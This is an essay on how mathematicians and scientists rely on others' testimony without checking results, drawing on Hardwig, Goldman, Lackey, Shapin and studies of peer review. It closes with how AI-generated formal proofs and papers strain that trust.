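# How expert communities decide what to believe without checking everything, and what AI-generated results change

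## Why experts accept most results without checking them

Experts in every field hold most of their professional beliefs on the word of other experts. A chemist looks up a boiling point instead of measuring it, and a mathematician uses a theorem without reading its proof. David Hume thought no kind of reasoning was more common or useful than reasoning from other people's reports. According to Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), most philosophers still agree that people could hardly know as much as they do without relying on such reports. Sociologists and historians have studied the journals, referees and reputations that sustain this trust. The subject has recently become a practical worry because AI systems now produce papers and proofs faster than people can read them.

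### What stands behind one citation

A mathematician who needs a fact about finite groups, the structures that describe the symmetries of an object, may find it quickest to cite the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite groups. The citation takes one line, but the original proof ran to 10,000 to 15,000 journal pages, in some 500 articles by more than 100 mathematicians, according to an estimate that Remmert and Waldecker repeat in *Big mathematics*. At an hour a page, which is quick for research mathematics, reading it would take one person five to seven and a half years of full-time work.

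Checking everything a paper relies on would also mean checking the sources of its sources. The Day, a news service for schools, suggests that a senior mathematician might cite 20 established proofs in one paper. If each of those rests on 20 more, there are 400 proofs to read two steps back and 8,000 three steps back. In practice the number levels off because the same standard theorems keep turning up, but it is still very high. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no cube is the sum of two cubes of positive whole numbers, and that the same holds for every higher power. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that in September 2026 AI agents from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wrote a complete proof of the theorem for a computer to check, using 29,500 intermediate theorems. This is not a count of papers, because a proof written for a computer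 divides the work differently from a printed one. Still, spending an hour on each theorem would take almost fifteen years of full-time work.

People in the field also guess that checking a result in full would take a very long time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a project to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem so that a computer can check it. In *Formalising Fermat* (2022), he estimated that the shortest known version would fill many thousands of pages, even if written for a reader who already knew all of undergraduate mathematics. The Day quotes him as believing that "no human, alive or dead, knows all the details" of it. In a 2018 mailing-list post, *What is the current state of the research about proving FLT?*, a contributor imagined paying a randomly chosen mathematician to check a randomly chosen paper and everything cited in its proof. The contributor guessed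 that 500 hours would probably not be enough if the paper was outside the mathematician's field.

Mathematicians rely on the theorems they cite, and Stoimenow (2012), in *Conduct and Correctness in Mathematical Publishing*, points out that a flaw in one theorem casts doubt on everything built on it, unless somebody has another proof. This applies to old theorems too, because mathematicians still use results that are centuries old. *Digital Mathematics Libraries* (2010) proposed recording every earlier result that a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, so that new work based on old work could keep its credibility.

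### The vocabulary

The mathematician in the example will do what nearly everyone does and take the classification as given. Several terms describe that situation more exactly.

*Testimony* is telling others that something is so, in speech or in writing. Examples include a colleague's remark that a lemma is fine and a published paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, much of what anyone knows about history, science and politics comes from testimony.

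*Epistemic dependence* is believing something for reasons that someone else has and you don't. The philosopher John Hardwig gave the idea its standard form in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), in which person B has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe something. Hardwig believed that smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence for it. The evidence a layman does have in a case like this is about the researchers, and whether they carried out the kind of inquiry that would settle the question. Our mathematician depends on a hundred or so group theorists in the same way. Hardwig says everyone ends up in this position because "intellect is too small and life too short."

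*Trust* here means relying on a source without checking the particular claim. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) describes a typical case, in which a mathematician wants to use a little-known result from an obscure journal, has no time, desire or ability to go through its long proof, and treats the result as a "black box". But according to *The role of testimony in mathematics* (Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen, 2020), many mathematicians will use a result without reading its proof only after several experts have vouched for the proof. The authors argue that this is because people with different backgrounds check proofs in different ways, so each additional reader may catch errors the others missed.

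The *division of epistemic labour* is the way a community divides the work of finding and checking results among its members. The classification of finite simple groups is one of the clearest examples in mathematics. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a plan that split the problem into cases, and individual mathematicians could then work on one case without mastering the rest. Remmert and Waldecker describe the resulting proof as one whose separate papers people can check, at least in principle, but which is difficult or impossible to understand as a whole.

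*Peer review*, which mathematicians call refereeing, is the examination of a paper by other specialists before a journal or conference accepts it. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023), a study based on 95 interviews, nearly all with journal editors, found that a mathematics paper often has only one referee, who usually knows the author's name. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem received far more attention. Two referees spent a whole summer on it and sent Wiles questions every day. The refereeing exposed a serious flaw, which took another year to repair. A favourable report does not settle whether later readers can rely on a paper. *On different reliability standards in current mathematical research* (2021) uses "reliable reference" only for a text whose results others can use without repeating the author's checks.

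A *preprint* is a paper made public before peer review. Mathematicians often post theirs on the arXiv server, and many get a daily alert listing the new ones in their area. The editors in Greiffenhagen's study knew that refereeing lets mistakes through, but they still preferred a refereed paper to a preprint because review "adds a bit of certainty".

An *informal proof* is an argument for human readers that leaves out steps the author expects them to supply. Phrases such as "it is easy to see that" mark these gaps. Greiffenhagen repeats a joke about a professor who is asked whether an "obvious" step really is obvious, thinks for twenty minutes and answers yes. Nearly all published proofs are informal, because a proof with every step written down would be too long for anyone to take in.

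A *formal proof* has no such omissions, because it is written in a computer language in which every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. One requirement for such a system, according to *Accepted Proofs* (Granville, 2023), is that one can decide in a finite time whether a proof in it is correct. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks whether a proof is correct. Lean is the one mathematicians use most, and Anthropic's Fermat proof is about 13 million lines of Lean code.

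### Checkable in principle, checked in practice

Mathematics is a good place to study reliance on experts because, in principle, it needs so little of it. A proof sets out its whole case on the page, and Greiffenhagen notes that a reader can, at least in theory, replicate a mathematical paper by reading it. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020) contrasts this with the empirical sciences, where repeating an experiment can take substantial resources.

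Hardwig's example shows how large those resources can be. In 1983 a team of 99 physicists submitted a paper on charmed particles, a short-lived kind of subatomic particle. The experiment was one of a series that cost perhaps $10 million. It took about 50 person-years to make the equipment and another 50 to collect the data. The team then went through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events, and found 47 that involved charm. One group of 40 people spent about 60 person-years on a third of the analysis. The published article is three and a half pages long, and even a careful reader could not tell from it whether someone had misjudged a photograph. Many of the 99 physicists would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in it. There was also little point in repeating the work, since one participant expected a better technique to overtake the result within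 three years.

Readers of mathematics can in principle check a proof themselves, but hardly any do. In *Desperately Seeking Mathematical Truth*, Nathanson (2008) writes that we know a proof is correct by checking it line by line. But knowledge of a theorem also depends on the correctness of every theorem used in its proof, which Nathanson calls "a shaky foundation" because many important theorems have only sketches of proofs. Even a single proof can be hard to check. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, whom Greiffenhagen cites, held that finding a mistake in an informal proof can take as much insight and luck as finding the proof did.

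In a survey of 118 American mathematicians, 72% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof correct because an academic journal had published it. Dreher and Heinze (2018), who report the figure in *Mathematicians' Criteria for Accepting Theorems and Proofs*, think it may be too high because more than half of that sample had never refereed a paper. Most of their own respondents, who were more senior, also accepted grounds other than step-by-step checking. One mathematician quoted in *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* described "a schism" between colleagues who refuse to use a result until they have understood its entire proof and those who see no need for this.

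The obstacles to checking in mathematics are time and skill, not the cost of accelerators or the loss of perishable samples. This makes the social side of trust easier to see, but it also limits how well the lessons apply to other fields. Jaffe and Quinn (1993), in *Theoretical mathematics*, judged the mathematical literature extraordinarily reliable compared with that of other sciences, and warned that "only a small pollution of serious errors" would force mathematicians to spend much more time checking. If they are right, mathematicians can safely leave most results unchecked because earlier authors were careful, and a field with a worse record could not safely do the same. Laboratory sciences also have no equivalent of a proof assistant.

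### The cost of producing a claim and the cost of checking it

By late 2026 AI systems were writing many papers, proofs and referee reports, and producing a plausible claim had become far easier than checking it. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof in eleven days. A person reading one line a second, without sleep, would need 150 days to finish it. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had written with Claude. It consisted of about seventeen million lines of Lean and a four-page note.

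Finding the error in a bad paper has always taken an expert days or weeks of close reading, but the problem stayed small because writing a convincing bad paper was also hard. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, said in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and would emphasise the wrong things, so an editor could often reject a paper on style alone. "But AI has broken that signal," Tao said. An AI system's argument looks convincing whether it is right or wrong, so a reader has to do the mathematics to find out.

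Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who works on mathematics with AI tools, describes one such case in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026). Fukui had sent a number theory journal a long paper on magic squares, which are grids of numbers in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. The paper claimed to prove that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers, a well-known open problem. The reviewer declined to look for an error, explaining that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a subtle mistake and that few number theorists would agree to search for it. The reviewer advised Fukui to write the proof out in Lean with the help of AI coding agents. Fukui spent months doing so and discovered that the argument depended on a claim the paper had never proved. The reviewer had judged the paper correctly without checking it, and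 had left the checking to the author.

Formal proof closes part of the gap, since a computer can check even a proof of seventeen million lines. People must still confirm that the formal statement means what everyone takes it to mean, and understand why the theorem is true. *The Reader Number*, a 2026 opinion essay, notes that rerunning a formal check is nearly free and needs no expertise in the mathematics, while readers with years of training said they would need weeks to understand each new AI result. Claims about a drug or an economy have no formal check to rerun, so the whole gap remains.

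### What kinds of evidence there are

Argument can only partly settle whether experts rely on each other sensibly. Philosophers can work out when it would be reasonable to take someone's word, but their reasoning doesn't establish whether people behave that way. Similarly, a mathematical model can show how much a second referee adds if both referees tend to miss the same mistakes, but researchers have to measure how often that happens.

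The obvious way to learn what experts do in practice is to ask them. Dreher and Heinze questioned 243 research mathematicians, but they caution that people describing their own habits may give the answer that sounds respectable. Greiffenhagen could partly address this by comparing interviews with more than 100 referee reports and letters, although the editors interviewed mostly talked about higher-ranking journals. Experiments avoid self-description. A researcher shows two groups the same argument under different names, so any difference in their judgements must come from the name or from chance. But these experiments are artificial, because a volunteer with a short proof and nothing at stake is not in the position of an author whose next paper depends on the result.

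Histories of particular mistakes show what can go wrong and how long an error can survive, but they are poor evidence of how often errors happen. In 1935 Maurice Lecat listed some 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians, but the list doesn't give an error rate because it doesn't count the published theorems without errors. Another often-repeated figure, that half of all printed mathematics papers contain a flaw, comes from a remark an editor made "somewhat in jest".

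Translating old proofs into Lean checks them more strictly, because the program stops at every gap. In the slides for *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard says that part of the motive was to check that the proof is in order, and reports that "everything seems fine so far". However, mathematicians tend to formalize famous theorems, which have already had the most readers. Nobody has audited a random sample of the obscure, least-read papers whose results people cite without checking the proofs.

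Measurements of the literature have the broadest coverage. Researchers can analyze millions of papers and track changes in their number, wording and references as AI writing spreads. These measurements can show that more papers are appearing or that their prose has changed, but not whether any particular paper is correct.

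## Philosophical and sociological accounts of trust in what others say

A mathematician who cites a theorem without reading its proof and a tourist who follows a stranger's directions both take someone's word. Philosophers disagree about what makes this reasonable. Some think a hearer needs a positive reason to believe the speaker, and others think having no reason to doubt the speaker is enough.

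### Reasons to believe or no reasons to doubt

Hume thought we believe reports because experience has taught us that reports usually match the facts. Philosophers call this view *reductionism* because it reduces learning from testimony to perceiving that someone has spoken, remembering that people have mostly been right, and inferring that this statement is probably right too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a main motive for this view is a worry about gullibility. If hearers needed no positive reasons to believe a speaker, anyone could reasonably believe a random blogger as long as nothing counted against the blog.

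It is hard to see where a hearer would get these reasons. C. A. J. Coady argued in *Testimony* (1992) that nobody has checked enough reports to know that people generally tell the truth. If you check what Alice says by asking Bill, and check Bill by asking Carly, you eventually have to return to Alice or find another witness. Checking everything in person would avoid this problem, but nobody has time to confirm more than a small fraction of what they have heard about history or medicine.

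Elizabeth Fricker, a leading modern defender of the view that hearers need positive reasons to believe what they are told, also gave up the claim that people in general are reliable. Testimony covers too many subjects to have one level of reliability. Most people, for example, report their own taste in music accurately but are much less reliable on politics. Fricker asks only that a hearer have reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion, and such reasons are easier to find. If a friend has told you about new puppies before, and each time you visited and saw the puppy, you have evidence about your friend that doesn't depend on anyone else's word.

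Critics answer that even this requirement is too demanding. Three-year-olds learn from their parents without having the experience to vet them, and Fricker responded by exempting young children. It is harder to exempt a tourist who asks a passer-by the way to a hotel. The tourist knows nothing about this person, but it seems reasonable to follow the directions. Defenders reply that the setting provides some evidence of the stranger's reliability. Other critics cite psychological research in which people were poor at spotting false statements, so the vetting Fricker wants may not work. That objection has less force in science, where readers judge an author by earlier work rather than tone of voice.

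Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suggests a way for reductionists to account for children's trust in what others say. Small children mostly hear adults talk about things they can both see, such as a cat or a toy under the piano, and they can follow an adult's gaze. They may therefore get good early evidence that speakers know what they are talking about. Goldman doesn't take the idea very far.

Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, took the opposite view. He thought people may rely on testimony without first proving it reliable, just as they rely on eyesight. He held that nature, or God, has given people a disposition to tell the truth, a disposition to believe what they hear, and some sense of when not to trust a speaker. Coady held a similar view. In 1993 Tyler Burge gave it its most exact modern form, the Acceptance Principle, under which a person may accept any intelligible statement that someone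 presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge argues that this right does not rest on experience, because an intelligible message is normally a sign of a rational source, and a rational source normally aims at truth. He later applied the same reasoning to proofs by computer.

A default right to believe what others say seems to cover too much. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no evidence against the report, so on Reid's and Burge's view it should be reasonable to believe it. But the finder has no idea what aliens write in notebooks, or whether they mean what they write, and most people feel that believing the report would be silly.

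The two camps give much the same advice when a hearer knows something about the speaker. Goldman describes a stranger in the street who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition. You understand it but have never considered whether it is likely to be true. Whether you should believe it depends heavily on whether the stranger turns out to be a mathematics professor you know or a nine-year-old. Hume's followers would say that the professor's position gives you the positive reason you need, and Reid's would say that the child's age takes away your right to believe. The reviewer who turned down Fukui's paper on magic squares, because claimed proofs of that problem nearly always fail, could have defended the decision in either camp's terms.

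### What the speaker contributes

Lackey thinks each camp places the whole burden on either the hearer or the speaker, and that both must contribute. The hearer needs only enough reason that relying on the speaker is not irrational, and the speaker must actually be reliable. A tourist with thin reasons can therefore learn from the passer-by, who does know where the hotel is. The notebook's finder has no reasons at all and so fails the hearer's condition. Lackey adds that the speaker's words must be reliable, but the speaker's beliefs need not be. In another of her examples, a teacher who privately rejects evolution teaches it accurately from good sources, and the pupils still learn biology.

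But a hearer can't see whether a speaker is reliable. Suppose two tourists have equally weak reasons to trust the person they ask, and one asks a competent local while the other asks someone confident but incompetent. On Lackey's view, only the first has a justified belief, although both behaved in the same way. Her account may well describe when relying on others succeeds, but it gives much less guidance to someone deciding whether to do so.

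Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), objects to treating a speaker's words as evidence. A footprint is evidence that somebody walked by, whether or not the walker wanted to leave it. Telling someone something is different because the speaker takes responsibility for its being true and, in effect, offers the hearer a guarantee. If it turns out false, the hearer has a complaint against the speaker. Philosophers call this the assurance view, and it suits mathematical publishing quite well. An author who states a theorem under their own name invites colleagues to build on it, and those who do will blame the author if it fails.

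Lackey replies with the case of an eavesdropper, who hears the same words from the same well-informed speaker as the person in the room. The speaker gave the eavesdropper no guarantee, but the eavesdropper seems to have just as good a reason to believe. Guarantees are also worthless from people who are in no position to give them. If Moran says that only a competent speaker's guarantee counts, then the competence appears to be what justifies the belief. Faulkner, in *Testimony and Trust*, tries to fill this gap with the hearer's trust in the speaker, and argues that this trust is better understood as something other than a belief about the speaker's reliability. The assurance view is more convincing as an explanation of why people who used a false theorem were wronged than of why they were justified in believing it.

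### Hardwig's argument

Most of these examples involve passers-by and friends, but Hardwig was interested in claims the hearer could not have checked even with plenty of time. His 1985 paper considers a person B who believes a statement p because A has reasons to believe it. Hardwig first argues that B's own reasons are not evidence for p. The case for p gets no stronger when B learns of A's evidence. He adds that a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence itself.

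Hardwig then supposes that B has not carried out the inquiry, lacks the training to do so, and perhaps could never acquire it. B can't judge the merits of A's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig puts himself in this position with relativity, having struggled unsuccessfully with first-year calculus. He still thinks B's belief is rational. Otherwise, he argues, a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and its members would become less rational as the culture learned more. He considers that absurd.

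Hardwig then concludes that it can be irrational to think for yourself, a claim readers have found hard to accept. A patient who doubts a cardiologist can consult other doctors, but that only makes the chain of authority longer. Patients who instead read up on the condition and diagnose themselves replace a trained judgement with a crude one. Hardwig allows laymen to reject an expert's opinion when the expert is lying, has an interest in the outcome, or is covering for colleagues. He adds that bias matters less among equals, because they can test each other's arguments and will detect the bias.

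This safeguard works only if experts test one another's claims. Hardwig notes that most footnotes citing earlier work are appeals to authority, and that experts constantly rely on others as laymen do, even within their own field. The theorists and experimentalists behind a particle physics result could not do each other's jobs, and neither group could build the equipment. So the people best placed to expose a careless colleague often take that colleague's word too.

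Suppose that A knows m and B knows n. C knows that A knows m, and sees that o follows from m. D knows that B knows n and that C knows o, and sees that p follows from n and o together. E knows only that D knows p. If there is no other way to establish p, nobody in the chain has checked the whole case for it. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is roughly like this, with a hundred authors instead of four, and a mathematician who cites it is in E's position.

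Hardwig offers two ways to describe E. Either E knows p "vicariously", without having the evidence for it and perhaps without fully understanding it, or only the community knows p. He leaves the choice to the reader, but suspects that many philosophers will find the second easier to accept because it preserves the old idea that a knower must have the evidence. However, it also requires them to accept that a group can know something that none of its members knows.

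Hardwig's second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), concerns what holds such a chain together. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, sets out its argument in detail. Hardwig proposes that if A knows that B knows p, then A knows p. He calls this knowledge blind because A lacks the reasons it depends on. Without this principle, he argues, we would have to accept that nobody knows anything in fields with too much evidence for one person, that people can know things while ignoring most of the best evidence, or that only communities know. He finds the first two implausible and sets the third aside this time.

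A therefore needs B to be truthful, competent and conscientious, and Hardwig asks how A could tell. He argues that self-interest is not enough to keep researchers honest, because they deal with each other too seldom and detect cheating too rarely. He also finds the official safeguards against fraud too weak. He concludes that scientists have no choice but to trust one another's character as well as their skill.

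His mathematical example is Louis de Branges's proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, a guess from 1916 about how large the coefficients of certain functions can be. De Branges announced a proof in 1984 in a book-length manuscript. He had reduced the problem to a family of inequalities that he could not prove. Walter Gautschi, a colleague at Purdue University who specialised in numerical computation, tested some of them by computer and found that they held. Gautschi then contacted Richard Askey, an authority on special functions, who recognised that he and George Gasper had published the needed result in 1976. Specialists in Leningrad later worked through the argument with de Branges in a series of seminars and confirmed it. The case is much smaller than the physics experiment with its 99 authors, but it has the same structure, because de Branges needed a theorem from a field he had not mastered,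 which Askey and Gasper had proved for other purposes.

### Replies to Hardwig

Kappel thinks Hardwig's principle is much less bold than it looks. Nobody can know something false, so if A knows that B knows p, A can work out that p is true. The principle follows from ordinary assumptions about knowledge and has little to do with trust, because A already has excellent grounds for thinking that B is right. The harder case, and probably the one Hardwig had in mind, is a team in which no member can vouch that the others have done their part. Kappel proposes that members can still know the joint result if their colleagues are trustworthy and their own trust is selective and responsive to warning signs. A social system can do the selecting for them, which in a university might mean hiring committees and journals.

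This is an attractive account of how an algebraist can know a theorem in analysis. As Kappel admits, it depends on a disputed theory in which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer has evidence. Kappel also raises a doubt about his own proposal. If someone is disposed to accept whatever a colleague reports on a subject, we would naturally say that this person believes the colleague is reliable, and presumably has some evidence for that. That evidence, rather than trust, may then be what justifies accepting the reports.

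Goldman accepts that laymen usually lack an expert's reasons, but denies that this makes their trust blind. They can still have reasons to think that the expert has good reasons, or better ones than a rival. Hardwig's 1985 formula already allowed for this. The two disagree largely about how often people can get such reasons, and Goldman thinks Hardwig gave up on finding them too quickly.

Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, argues that science does not need trust. He defines trusting scientists as assuming that they do have good reasons for what they report, and relying on them as assuming only that they can have good reasons and are trying to. He compares this to baseball. Ty Cobb, one of the best hitters in history, got a hit in fewer than four of every ten attempts. No sensible manager would trust a player to get a hit, but managers rely on hitters every day and have good grounds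 for choosing one over another. Scientists could treat their colleagues the same way. Machery mentions a senior researcher who discovered that a junior colleague had been inventing data. On his view, she can continue doing research without trusting people as she did before, by relying on collaborators when she has some evidence of their competence and honesty.

Machery grants that scientists do trust each other, and claims only that they could manage without it. Doing without trust becomes a problem when a paper combines many results. Someone who relies on a source without trusting it believes only that the source might be right, so a paper that uses twenty such results is subject to the doubt about each. If each has a 95% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are correct is about 36%. Mathematicians state their theorems without allowing for this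 doubt, so either they trust their sources in Machery's full sense or they claim more than they should.

Hardwig worried that his conclusions threatened autonomy, equality and democracy. Lorraine Code, in *An Ecology of Epistemic Authority* (2011), contrasts trust among scientists with a case in which an unaccountable institution imposed its knowledge from above. She suggests that Hardwig's account carries over to democratic life less easily than philosophers have assumed. Researchers can usually leave a team or question their teammates, but people affected by an official finding may be unable to do either.

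### Betrayal, and not asking

Philosophers disagree substantially about what trust is, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. Much of the modern discussion goes back to Annette Baier's essay *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which distinguishes trust from mere reliance by what happens when it fails. Kant's neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been late, but he would not have betrayed them. Someone who trusts another person counts on that person's goodwill and accepts the risk that it will be missing. That is why a colleague's fabricated data hurts in a way that a faulty instrument does not. The researcher in Machery's example called her colleague's fraud a betrayal.

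Goodwill explains trust between friends and close collaborators better than it explains a reader's trust in a journal article. A mathematician who uses a lemma from a stranger's paper need not suppose that the stranger wishes anybody well, because a lemma proved carefully out of vanity is just as sound. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, objects to defining trust as reliance plus some extra ingredient, such as goodwill or commitment, and argues that philosophers should treat trust as basic and explain the rest in terms of it. Levy (2022), in *In Trust We Trust*, discusses betrayals in academic life and argues that academics should not react by trusting less.

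C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) defines trusting something as no longer asking whether it will do its job, which doesn't require goodwill. A climber who trusts a rope doesn't keep re-examining it halfway up the cliff, and can attend to the climbing instead. On this definition, people can trust ropes, floors and search engines as well as one another. The attitude is useful because attention is scarce, but risky because someone who has stopped asking is slow to notice that the rope has frayed. A follower of Baier will object that Nguyen has described taking things for granted, and that only people can betray us. Nguyen answers that people do feel something close to betrayal when equipment they have built their lives around fails.

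Nguyen's account comes closest to describing how mathematicians use the literature. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, quote Thomas Hales on a 1,728-page proof by Frederick Almgren. Hales wondered whether the reputations of the author and the editors were enough to cite it, and thought he would be lucky to get through the proof in a year. By Nguyen's standard, Hales did not trust the result while he was wondering, whatever he did later. A colleague with the same evidence who cited it without a second thought would have trusted it.

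### Goldman's list of evidence

None of this tells a non-expert whom to believe when two experts contradict each other. Goldman points out that a default right to believe what people say doesn't help, because nobody can believe both. He defines an expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions in it. A novice can't inspect that stock directly, but Goldman lists five things a novice can look at: the arguments the rivals give, how many other experts agree with each, qualified judges' assessments of them (including degrees and posts), their interests and biases, and their track records.

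De Branges's proof is a good test of the list because we now know it was correct. In early 1984, before the meetings in Leningrad, an algebraist might have heard from de Branges that he had settled the conjecture and from a specialist that this was probably another mistake.

The algebraist can't follow the arguments, so they are little use. Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something by watching a debate. If one side answers every objection and the other can't, that is some sign of who knows more, though a fluent or well-coached speaker can give the same impression. In early 1984 few people had read the manuscript, so there was hardly any debate to watch and little agreement to count. Goldman also shows that additional people who agree add nothing when they merely repeat one another. Credentials did not settle the question, since both men would have had good ones.

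Interests can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Pure mathematicians seldom have money at stake, but de Branges stood to become famous if people believed him, while the doubter had little to gain either way. De Branges's track record gave more reason for doubt, because in 1964 he had announced an incorrect solution to another celebrated problem, about invariant subspaces.

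So the evidence on Goldman's list favoured the doubter, but the doubter was mistaken. This doesn't refute Goldman, who says only that such evidence can make one expert more credible than another. The algebraist would have had good reasons for a false opinion. But the list is meant for people who won't check the claim themselves. If every specialist had followed it, nobody would have read the manuscript and the proof would have stayed unconfirmed. A field also needs a few people willing to spend months checking a claim even when the evidence on the list counts against it.

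Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best of the five kinds of evidence, and he explains how a novice could assess one. Ordinary people cannot judge some expert statements when they are made but can easily check them later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. Car owners can likewise see whether a mechanic's repair worked. After enough such successes, a novice can reasonably conclude that the expert has some special way of knowing, and can then place a little trust in people the expert has trained or recommends.

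This works much less well in pure mathematics, because hardly any theorems become obvious to outsiders. Counterexamples are the exception. Euler conjectured that a fifth power could never be the sum of fewer than five other fifth powers, but in 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin reported that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, which anyone with a pocket calculator can confirm. For a long proof, an outsider who wants to know a mathematician's track record has to ask other mathematicians, and so depends on Hardwig's chain again.

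### Merton, Shapin and whose word counts

Sociologists and historians have mostly asked instead what arrangements lead scientists to believe one another. In a 1942 essay, the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that he thought governed science. Under one of them, *organized scepticism*, scientists are supposed to withhold judgement until the evidence is in and to examine every claim by the same impersonal standards. Merton noticed that fraud seemed to be very rare in science. He thought this was because scientists' work was public and testable and their colleagues policed it more strictly than in almost any other occupation, not because scientists were unusually honest.

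Hardwig's 1991 paper contradicts this, finding the policing too weak to replace trust in people's character. Merton thought the character of individual scientists hardly matters as long as the institution works. The cancer-drug figures fit his view poorly, since every one of those reports had been through the channels that were meant to be impersonal, and the conclusions still varied with the funding. The figures don't quite prove Hardwig's point either, because companies may choose to study drugs that already look promising, and honest researchers can produce a biased sample of trials.

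Mathematics ought to be the best case for Merton's norms, because readers can check a proof on the page. But Geist and colleagues suspect that peer review only looks like organized scepticism and that mathematicians depend on testimony as much as anyone. They quote a mathematician who described the temptation, when refereeing a fifty-page paper by a famous author under time pressure, to think that "he's publishing it, not I" and leave the correctness to him. Readers, meanwhile, assume that the referee checked. Geist and colleagues also quote Nathanson's complaint that every field has "bosses" who declare new results right or wrong. Such bosses conflict with Merton's norms but don't refute them, because the norms describe what scientists approve of. Nathanson's indignation is some evidence that mathematicians approve of those norms.

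The historian Steven Shapin's *A Social History of Truth* (1994) examines the circle of Robert Boyle, the chemist and founding member of the Royal Society, in the period when modern science was taking shape. Shapin argues that the Society's fellows constantly took one another's word, although their motto told them to take nobody's, and that they relied on existing English social distinctions to decide whose word to take. A gentleman had an independent income, so nobody could buy his testimony. His honour depended on telling the truth, and calling him a liar invited a duel. Servants, tradesmen and most women depended on somebody else, so people discounted what they said. Boyle's paid technicians did much of the work on his experiments, but his reports seldom name them, and the results were credible because Boyle vouched for them.

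Shapin also collected the maxims that Boyle's contemporaries used to judge a report. It should be plausible, agree with other reports, and come first-hand from someone skilled, honest and with no stake in the matter. Much of this overlaps with the list Goldman wrote three centuries later for jurors and patients, but Boyle's contemporaries inferred skill, honesty and independence from a person's rank. Rank was some evidence, since a rich man may be harder to bribe, but it was very poor evidence of who had watched the air pump most closely, which was often the technician.

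Philosophers and historians disagree about what an account of trust should explain. Goldman defines experts by the truth of their beliefs, and asks whether a sign such as a good record is actually associated with being right. Shapin deliberately sets that question aside, treats as truth whatever a community has accepted as true, and asks how its members came to accept it. Goldman argues against a more extreme position, which he associates with Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, that scientists' beliefs come entirely from negotiation with other scientists. If that were so, he says, agreement among scientists would never give an outsider any reason to believe them. Shapin's history doesn't depend on that position. It is compatible with Boyle having been right about the air, and with a gentleman's word having been a fairly good guide in some matters and a bad one in others.

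Shapin ends by arguing that modern science still depends on personal trust. The public may trust institutions, but specialists in a small field still know one another and know whose results to believe. Outsiders get much less attention. ThatsMaths' *De Branges's Proof of the Bieberbach Conjecture* (2021) observes that anyone can post a claimed proof of a famous conjecture on arXiv, but mathematicians will probably ignore it unless they already know the author's name.

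## Arguments over whether an AI system's claim can be taken on trust

The accounts of testimony so far assume that the speaker is a person. Philosophers have given four main answers to what changes when an AI system produces the claim instead. Some hold that a machine cannot testify, because nobody is accountable for its output. Others would widen the concept of testimony to include machines. Many regard an AI system as an instrument and would trust it as far as its measured reliability allows. Burge's 1998 argument about computer proofs suggests that people are entitled to accept a machine's output by default, much as they accept their own memories.

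We can test these answers on one case. Ana, a number theorist, needs a lemma for a paper and receives ten pages that seem to prove it. The same text, word for word, might come from a colleague she respects, an author she has never heard of, or an AI system she asked for help. She has to decide how strongly to believe the lemma both before and after she works through the pages.

### Nobody answers for the claim

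Most writers on AI ethics agree that a machine cannot be morally responsible for what it does. If it causes harm, either some person has to answer for it or nobody does, a problem philosophers call the responsibility gap. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a second gap follows from it. They use the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that asserting something is an action, in which the speaker commits to defending the claim with reasons and behaving as if it were true. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and run, hasn't really asserted anything. Nobody can hold a machine to this kind of commitment, so Sparrow and Flenady conclude that its outputs are not testimony.

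Brandom's example is a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, a hearer can infer that something red is nearby, just as one could from a photocell. But the parrot doesn't grasp that red things are coloured or that they aren't green, so Brandom says it works at most as a measuring instrument. Sparrow and Flenady think the same of AI systems. An AI system's output can justify a belief only if some person vouches for it and remains answerable for it. If the output turns out to be false, "the machine said so" excuses the person without justifying the claim. We seldom notice that a person has to vouch for the output, because a manufacturer or regulator has usually vouched for the machine before we use it.

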